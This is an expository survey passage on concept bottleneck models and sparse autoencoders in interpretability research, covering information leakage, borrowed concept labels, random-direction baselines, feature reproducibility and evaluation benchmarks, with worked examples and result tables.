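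The usual bird dataset is a poor basis for firm conclusions about leakage because its concept labels are noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on CBMs and found that 72 used it. They offer generated data instead, including images of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts according to a known rule. With such data, researchers could leave one relevant body part out of the concept labels and check whether the leaked information represents that part or something irrelevant, such as the robot's colour.

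## Post-hoc concept bottlenecks and borrowed labels

A concept bottleneck model needs training pictures that people have labelled with concepts, and few datasets have such labels. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks can instead take their concepts from another collection of pictures or from a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text together. They keep an already trained network frozen, add a layer that turns its activations into concept scores, and fit a new classifier to those scores. The new classifier is often almost as accurate as the original network, but it can be just as accurate with meaningless concepts.

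### Fitting a bottleneck to a frozen network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced the original version, PCBM. It has three steps:

1. For each concept, fit a CAV to the frozen network's activations, using pictures from any collection that has labels for the concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of pictures per concept.
2. Project the activation of each picture in the actual task onto the CAVs, which gives its concept scores.
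3. Train a classifier that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the scores, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.

Only the first step uses concept labels, so the task's own images don't need them. If no suitable concept-labeled images exist, PCBM can use CLIP, a vision-language model that maps an image and a matching text to similar vectors. When CLIP is also the frozen network, its vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the CAV for stripes.

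Two later systems let a model label the task's own pictures instead:

| System | Source of the concept names | What the concept layer learns from |
|---|---|---|
| PCBM | A labelled collection, or a database of general knowledge | Example pictures, or CLIP's numbers for the name |
| Label-free CBM | A language model | CLIP's rating of how well each picture matches each name |
| VLG-CBM | A language model | Yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a program that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes |

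PCBM works well on some tasks. With only eight concepts, it scored 0.947 at telling malignant from benign skin lesions, compared with 0.963 for the original network, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 borrowed concepts, and to 60.0% with 527 concepts from CLIP. For such cases, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid, which adds a second classifier that uses the activation directly. The hybrid raised accuracy with the 170 borrowed concepts to 68.0%, but part of its prediction bypasses the concepts. The researchers report that the second classifier mostly corrects mistakes, but accept that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

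The method has strong practical advantages. On the bird pictures, an ordinary CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to match PCBM's performance. People can also edit the final classifier, for instance by removing a concept it shouldn't use. In a user study, such edits improved performance significantly without retraining or data from the new setting.

However, an explanation from any of these systems describes the new classifier, not the one it replaced. Even for the new classifier, the explanation is true only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

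### Why meaningless concepts can work

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. PCBM, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. The results were similar for CIFAR-10, the bird images and a set of artificial shapes.

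The toy zebra network shows how this is possible. Suppose the third number in every activation equals the first minus the second, as it does in (3, 1, 2). Each activation then has the form (s, t, s − t), so only two numbers vary freely. Take two arbitrary directions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and name them "violin" and "teapot". Their scores are

violin = s + (s − t) = 2s − t = 5

teapot = 2t + (s − t) = s + t = 4

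Adding the two equations gives 3s = 9, so s is 3 and t is 1, and we have recovered the whole activation. The classifier doesn't need to do this as a separate step. The zebra logit was twice the first number plus the second minus the third, which is s + 2t, and this equals

5/3 × teapot − 1/3 × violin = 20/3 − 5/3 = 5

These two weights give the correct logit for every photograph, so the classifier loses no accuracy. But its explanation is that teapots count strongly in favour of "zebra" and violins count slightly against it.

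Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the general result in the same way. Suppose an activation a has d numbers but only m of them can vary independently:

1. We can write a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed table that turns them into the full activation.
2. K random concepts give the scores c = Pa = (PU)z, where P is a table of random numbers with one row per concept.
3. If K is at least m, the table PU almost certainly loses no information about z. A matrix called its pseudoinverse, (PU)†, therefore recovers it: z = (PU)†c.
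4. If W holds the original class weights, the original logits are Wa = WU(PU)†c.

In the last line, c is multiplied by a single fixed weight matrix, so an ordinary linear classifier can reproduce the original logits from the random scores.

Activations in real networks don't fit this assumption exactly. Evidence suggests they lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions (m) than the activation has numbers (d). For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of random directions needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. Undoing the projection may then take a more flexible classifier than a weighted sum. The derivation also places no limit on the number of weights, whereas a classifier restricted to a few concepts per prediction is less able to undo the projection.

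Their experiments still show that accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful. They propose testing the concept layer on its own, and call it faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's own images. This definition is narrower than faithfulness to everything the model computes, and it is separate from information leakage. In one of their tests, every concept prediction was correct, but the trained classifier still used extra information in the scores.

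### Concepts learned from the wrong pictures

A CAV can separate stripes from other textures perfectly in one collection and fail in another, because the same concept looks different there. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already found that CAVs for the same concept from two collections were almost unrelated. Schmalwasser and colleagues add a way to estimate the damage, using a result from the theory of transferring models between datasets:

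error on the task ≤ error on the borrowed pictures + ½ × divergence + two further terms

One of the two remaining terms accounts for the limited number of pictures. The other is the error of the best single rule for both collections. The paper treats this error as negligible because it assumes the concept means the same in both.

To estimate the divergence, they train a classifier to tell the two collections apart by their activations. If it misclassifies a share ε of the pictures, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2ε). This is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it makes no mistakes. The inequality uses half the divergence, which is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes. Since the error on a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 1 anyway, the inequality then puts no useful limit on it.

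The estimate is more useful as a warning sign. Its correlation with the actual change in error was above 0.9 across four collections of artificial shapes, and above 0.85 when the bird pictures were compared with Broden, the collection that PCBM often borrows from. Calculating it doesn't require concept labels for the task, which users of these systems lack.

### Random and consistent labelling errors

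Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM avoid this problem by learning from the task's own images, but the labels may be wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the pattern of labelling errors matters more than their number.

Suppose a concept layer has to learn "boat" from activations with two numbers, one for boats and one for water. Boats on water, boats on land, water without boats and pictures with neither are equally common. One labeller flips a quarter of the labels at random. Another answers "boat" whenever there is a boat or water, so it is wrong only about water without boats, which is also a quarter of the pictures. Fitting a weighted sum plus a constant to each set of labels gives these scores:

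| Picture | Correct labels | Random errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Boat on land | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Water, no boat | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the layer trained on random errors classifies every picture correctly. The layer trained on consistent errors detects a boat in every picture of empty water, because the water accounts for half of what a boat at sea scores above the constant.

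The general condition for a linear concept layer is that

average of (label given − correct label) × activation = 0

for every number in the activation. When the condition holds, the wrong labels lead to the same layer as the correct ones. With the consistent labeller, the average for the water number is 0.25, so water gains weight. With the random labeller it is 0. The average for the boat number isn't 0 even then, because a flip can only lower the label of a picture with a boat and raise the label of one without. That is why the scores shrink towards 0.5, but no picture crosses the threshold.

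### A test with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested how much this matters on Elements, a dataset of computer-generated shapes that Nicolson and colleagues had used to test CAVs. The frozen network had learned from pictures with several objects, and the new task was to name the colour, texture and shape of a single object. There are 36 possible combinations, so guessing is right 2.8% of the time.

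They compared two final classifiers. One was trained on the concept scores in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule, which classifies anything red, striped and square as a red striped square. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the correct rule should work.

| Concepts learned from | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
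| The task's pictures, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects that all show the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Unlike pictures, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| The task's pictures, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| The task's pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| The task's pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
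| The task's pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy does not reflect the differences in the last column. With concepts from dissimilar pictures, the correct rule gives the right answer 21% of the time. With Grounding DINO's labels, the rule is barely better than guessing, so the trained classifier must be using the scores for something other than their stated meaning. A person who corrected a concept in such a model could not predict the effect.

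Concept accuracy is also a poor guide. Each object has only one colour, one texture and one shape, so a layer that nearly always predicts "absent" is mostly right. This probably explains how Grounding DINO's labels led to 85% concept accuracy but 4% with the correct rule, since the program seldom detected these concepts. The opposite happened in the second row, where the directions were almost identical to the correct ones (cosine similarity 0.97), so the layer probably ranked the concepts correctly but set its thresholds badly.

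Grounding DINO learned from natural pictures, and these images were geometric shapes on a white background, so the 4% doesn't estimate how it performs on photographs. The result shows how bad the labels can get without any effect on accuracy. On the birds, errors by all three labelling models correlated with the network's activations, which is the risk described in the theory, but people's own labels for those birds are unreliable, and there is no correct rule to apply.

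Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest choosing between labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. By this measure, Grounding DINO is the best of the three on the shapes (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). The percentages for the correct rule give the opposite order, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. Three close values are too few to dismiss the measure, but they count against it. The measure also requires correct concept labels, which the divergence estimate doesn't.

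### Are the named concepts in the picture?

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, checked PCBM's explanations against people's labels for the bird pictures. They rebuilt the model with 112 concepts and found the concept that contributed most to each prediction, measuring contribution as the concept's score times its weight. The bird had that concept in only 55.4% of correctly classified pictures. Across the five largest contributions, the figure was 45.8%. In one example, the concept that contributed most to the prediction "American redstart" was a white throat, but the bird's throat was black.

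This may partly be a problem of presentation. If a concept has a negative score and a negative weight, their product is positive, so the absence of a white throat can count in favour of a redstart. A list that shows only "white throat" then gives the reader the opposite of the reason. Ranking concepts by score alone raised the figure from 55.4% to 85.4%, which fits this interpretation. But the explanations users see are still misleading, and ranking by score alone can favour concepts whose weights are too small to affect the prediction much.

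Aysel and colleagues also tested where in the image the concepts respond. They drew a heatmap for each concept that belongs to a body part and checked whether the strongest twelfth of the heatmap contained the centre of that part. For the concept with the largest contribution, it did so 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a randomly placed region of the same size. Widening the region to half the picture raised the figure to 59.0%. One heatmap for grey legs covered the bird's whole body. They describe their measures as sanity checks and don't claim to measure how useful an explanation is.

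Aysel and colleagues also measured whether the species with large weights for each concept were the ones that people had labelled with it. On a scale from −1 to 1, many concepts scored near 0 or below, and "black eyes" scored −0.63. Weights can reasonably differ from labels, because a classifier may ignore a feature that most species share, but a strongly negative score is hard to reconcile with the concept's name.

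### Auditing one concept at a time

*ConceptSMILE* applies a similar check to medical images. Its test used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections. The three concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The segmentation program MedSAM and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL each rated the concepts. For every photograph, the researchers blacked out 50 different combinations of about seven regions.

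If a rating depends on the right evidence, it should change more when the mask covers more of that evidence. The table gives the range of this correlation across the four collections, and the number of collections in which it was statistically significant:

| Concept | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41–0.62 (2 of 4) | 0.18–0.45 (0 of 4) |
| Blood vessels | 0.13–0.50 (0 of 4) | 0.58–0.71 (4 of 4) |
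| Optic disc | 0.31–0.49 (1 of 4) | 0.17–0.38 (0 of 4) |

The vision-language model responded to the right evidence for vessels but not reliably for the other two concepts, so averaging over the concepts would mislead anyone who wanted to borrow its labels. The researchers also stamped an irrelevant date or hospital logo on the photographs and scored how much of each explanation stayed the same, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the logo, MedSAM's explanations for vessels scored only 0.25 to 0.43. Its explanations for the optic disc scored above 0.9 in three collections but 0.45 in the fourth.

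These figures are rough because each collection has only ten photographs, and the altered pictures are unrealistic, as in other deletion tests. No clinicians took part, and the researchers state that the audit doesn't prove that a concept causes a model's output.

### Concepts from the network's own features

Borrowed concepts may also be unsuited to the task. For skin lesions, language models proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a project at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, take the concepts from the frozen network instead. Their method, M-CBM, works as follows:

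1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's activations down into recurring features.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts pictures, looks at ten pictures that activate a feature strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 pictures per concept as showing it or not.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a linear classifier predicts the answer from its output.

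De Santis and colleagues chose not to use the autoencoder's features directly as the bottleneck, because a feature's name is only a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), an earlier method, does use them directly. It works only with CLIP and names each feature after the text whose embedding is closest.

To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class, ignoring signs. If four concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the answer is three. These are the accuracies when the average is five:

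| Method | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| *Discover-then-Name*, better version | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The limit of five concepts per prediction is an average, and other concepts can supply the remaining 5%. An Engineers Ireland article about the work incorrectly describes the limit as only five concepts for each prediction.

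The original VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in pictures of classes expected to have it, so a concept label also reveals the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the original system still came close to the full network's accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction. Modifying the system to search every picture for every concept removed this shortcut and lowered its accuracy.

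M-CBM was more accurate with its real concepts than with random words when predictions relied on three to five concepts. With ten or more, real concepts and random words gave about the same accuracy. This fits the derivation for random directions, because a classifier that combines more scores can recover more of the activation. Even with few concepts, random words did much better than guessing, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of concepts doesn't eliminate leakage.

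The quality of the labels is less certain. GPT-4.1 agreed with people's labels for the birds 69.5% of the time when it saw 25 pictures at once, and 74.0% when it saw one at a time. Labeling ImageNet one picture at a time would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250. People's labels are noisy too. But most features are absent from most birds, so always answering "absent" would also match people's labels often.

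M-CBM's concept layer predicted new labels well, scoring 90.0% on the birds, where guessing would score 50%, compared with 62.0% for the modified VLG-CBM. However, the new labels also came from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 consistently mislabeled blue water as a blue wing, the concept layer could learn the same mistake without lowering its score. De Santis and colleagues say that high scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. Applying Schmalwasser and colleagues' test to M-CBM would require a dataset with reliable concepts and a known rule.

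The final step is easier to verify. M-CBM misclassified one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the prediction. This confirms that the new classifier used the score, but it doesn't show what in the image had raised it.

Starting from the network's features also doesn't guarantee an explanation of the original network, because M-CBM learns a new concept layer and a new classifier. Selecting the concepts can make the new model differ even more from the original. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method that applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP and has a language model score the candidate concepts. The language model is instructed to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help to tell classes apart and avoid shortcuts such as the background. Dropping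 the other concepts may produce a better classifier, but if the original network relied on the background, it also removes the concept that would have revealed this.

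## Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Like ICE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds concepts in a network's activations without labels. ICE looks for about ten concepts in pictures of one class, whereas an SAE learns tens of thousands from everything the network processes. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, though an SAE also had the lowest errors in the SURF benchmark, and FaCT places one inside an image classifier. However, SAEs with partly random components score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

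### Superposition and the dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each number often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than an activation has numbers. Each concept has its own direction, and the directions can overlap because only a few concepts are present at a time.

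Suppose an activation has two numbers but the network represents three concepts, with directions spaced evenly around a circle:

stripes = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), grass = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only stripes are present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). It extends 2 along the stripes direction and −1 along each of the others. Replacing negative values with zero gives the correct scores of 2, 0 and 0. But if stripes and wheels are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each scores only 0.5 instead of 1. So two numbers can represent three concepts as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

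An SAE tries to recover such directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of concept scores z, and its decoder turns the scores back into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one concept, which researchers usually call a feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

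‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the scores)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using too many features. In the example with stripes and wheels, the reconstruction from two scores of 0.5 is half the activation, so the squared error is 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35.

Other designs control the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each token, BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a minimum score for each feature. None of these designs can recover every feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

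### Is a dictionary of 73,728 concepts an explanation?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each SAE had 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active on an average token, depending on the setting. At 160 active features per token, a 100-token passage has 16,000 concept scores. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, found an average of 552 active features per small image patch in one layer of the vision model DINOv2.

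Nobody could take in an explanation that long. The dictionary is more like a reference work, where a person can look up a feature and see when it is active. To explain a particular output, someone still has to rank the active features and show only the top few. The omitted features then correspond to the residual in ICE.

The features also need names, and there are too many for people to do the naming. Korznikov and colleagues used a common automated procedure:

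1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common, for example "sentiment terms".
3. Give a second language model the description and 100 new passages, of which 50 activate the feature, and ask it to predict which ones do.

The share of correct predictions is the interpretability score, and guessing would give 0.5. The score measures whether the name predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the model's output. It can also be high for names that are too broad. If a feature responds only to tennis, the name "sport" will still score well, because few of the other 50 passages will be about sport.

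### Does editing a feature do what its name predicts?

A better test of a feature's name is to turn the feature up and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, compared several ways of steering a language model's text towards a concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAEs did worse than other simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the SAEs did badly largely because their features had poor labels.

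The researchers took labels from people instead of a language model. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", so the researchers looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. To steer the model, they set the feature's score to a fixed high value on every token, rebuilt the activation, added back the residual so that nothing else was lost, and ran the rest of the model. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the text for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept.

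With this selection, the SAEs came close to LoRA, a standard method of retraining a small part of a model, though prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that the features were "surprisingly causal" of their labels even with only the interpretability parts of the procedure. This is good evidence that some SAE features do what their names predict, but it is little evidence about a typical feature, because the researchers chose the best few dozen pairs and tuned the strength of the edit separately for each one.

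For vision models, there is more evidence about the effects of features than about their names. Li removed features from image models and found that many had a reproducible effect on the output, as described below. He also asked whether features with the same effect in two SAEs had the same name, but the object labels in his images covered too few features to tell.

### Putting the reconstruction back

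Another test checks the whole dictionary at once. Researchers replace a layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They often compare the damage with what happens when they replace the activation with zeros:

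loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

This can make an SAE look better than it is. If the loss is 3 originally, 11 with zeros and 3.4 with the SAE, the SAE recovers 7.6/8, or 95%. But the rise of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by a third, since e^(−0.4) is about 0.67. The score is still high because zeros damage the model so badly.

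As with ICE, even a perfect result would not show that the model uses these directions. To test that, researchers need data whose true features they already know.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations of 100 numbers, each a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features each, set to use about 20 at a time, so the SAEs had the right dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a true feature, meaning one of the 3,200 random directions, as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

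In the simpler version of the test, all the features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the data contained enough information to recover them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which uses nested dictionaries) also recovered almost none. Even so, these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

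In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can miss so many features and still explain so much of the variance. With the frequencies used in the test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%, so missing the rare features lowers explained variance only a little. The calculation also makes TopK's result puzzling, because TopK recovered far more features than the others but explained no more of the variance. Explained variance evidently doesn't distinguish a dictionary with many correct features from one with few.

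The artificial data differ from real activations because the features occurred independently of one another, and 20 active features in 100 dimensions may also be more crowded than in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on another group's data, which had more realistic relationships between features, and TopK again came closest to the true features. But its advantage did not carry over to real language models, where partly random versions of TopK did almost as well as the trained one.

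### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different comparison there. They trained SAEs in the normal way and also trained three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
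- In the frozen encoder version, the weights that determine what each feature responds to are random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, most of one SAE's directions had hardly moved from their random starting points, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

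If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned real features, trained SAEs should easily beat all three versions. The headline results were much closer. On interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Probing measures how well a single feature can detect a given concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Causal editing uses a test called RAVEL, in which researchers swap some of the feature scores for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

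Each headline figure comes from whichever restricted version did best on that test. The full results for the BatchTopK design, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, are more mixed:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
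| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing.

### What the random versions do and don't rule out

The interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so it's not surprising that the features still respond to recognisable things. The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison, and it did much worse. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while trained features averaged 0.90. Still, 30% is a lot for features whose response is a random projection of the activation, so a convincing name is weak evidence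 about any single feature.

Another problem with probing is that it picks the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will match by chance.

The causal editing score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail completely on the first and succeed completely on the second, so it would score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B seems to show this. It explained none of the variance and was no better than chance at probing, but it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Measured from 0.5, the trained SAE in the table gains 0.22 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. The frozen encoder gains 0.14, so much of the effect is possible without learning what each feature responds to.

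Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at editing, and its directions aren't entirely random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a particular true feature lies within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 random directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start, which may be enough for a useful edit. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with such a feature to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681.

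These results are strong evidence against the tests and weaker evidence against SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their findings a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three restricted versions alongside it and report the difference on every test.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) also found flaws in these tests. He scored one SAE repeatedly to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be unlikely to be noise. For one-feature probing, the threshold was 0.035, so the headline gap of 0.03 could be noise. For interpretability, it was 0.016, so the 0.03 gap is probably real. Two other standard tests were worse. Their scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer, and on artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained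 SAEs on one of them. Probing did better, since its scores on artificial data rose with the number of true features an SAE had found.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights, and in many settings the features had interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so the names given to its features must reflect patterns in the text or in the network's architecture. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* said researchers had accepted the result in their replies but attributed part of it to the naming procedure. For example, features that respond to a single word are easy to name and occur even in a random network. According to the paper, some features of trained models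 clearly come from learned computation, but average scores can't identify which ones.

### Do the same features come back?

If a feature reflects the network rather than the SAE's random starting point, a second SAE trained from a different starting point should also find it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the number of features that rarely reappeared but didn't eliminate them.

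Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features lay in a similar part of the activation space from one SAE to the next, so they weren't just noise, but each SAE divided that part up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared a single plane. The SAEs found the plane but not the individual features. Similarly, NMF can split the same activations into different sets of concepts that fit equally well.

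This measure also separates trained networks from random ones. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the interpretability scores could still be high. Stability therefore provides a useful check that naming features doesn't, but it doesn't prove that a feature is real. Every SAE could make the same mistake, such as merging two features that always occur together.

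Larger dictionaries are less reproducible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of SAEs of the same size, and also checked which features had a match in every larger dictionary:

| Features in the dictionary | Matched in a second SAE of the same size | Matched in all larger dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

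Many features persist across training runs, but the list of concepts an analyst sees depends partly on the autoencoder's random starting point and size. On the vision model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found an average cosine of only 0.53 to 0.56 between matched features from different runs. Estimates vary with the network, the design and how strictly features are matched. Chanin cites an earlier figure of about 30% shared features.

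Good scores don't guarantee reproducible features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. Training on 5 million tokens gave results close to the full version's on the loss test and probing, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

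A feature can also be unreliable within a single SAE. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active. When they let TopK use 128 features per token instead of 32, reconstruction improved, but the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. A rare feature often barely makes the top k, so a small change in wording can push it out. Adding a training term that keeps such features ahead of their closest competitors raised survival by 8.8 percentage points.

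Li compared the effects of features, whereas the comparisons above all look at directions or activity. In two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, he removed a feature and measured the change in the model's output, then did the same with the matching feature from a second SAE. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

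Trained SAEs pass this test and random ones fail it. The random directions were almost certain to fail, since a random direction is very unlikely to point the same way as a learned one. The shuffled matches are the fairer control, because both features in each pair were learned. Even so, in at least one setting most of the matched features had different effects, and an analyst who had trained only one SAE would not know which features these were.

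### Certifying an SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for deciding when an SAE preserves enough of a language model's behaviour. It develops the test of putting the reconstruction back into the model. They first collect the features that are active on one set of texts, then use only those features on new texts, and prove that

model's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + Δ × η

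The average change is the absolute change in loss caused by reconstruction, averaged over the texts. η is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the collection, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that could result. The full version adds a margin because the researchers estimate these quantities from a limited number of texts.

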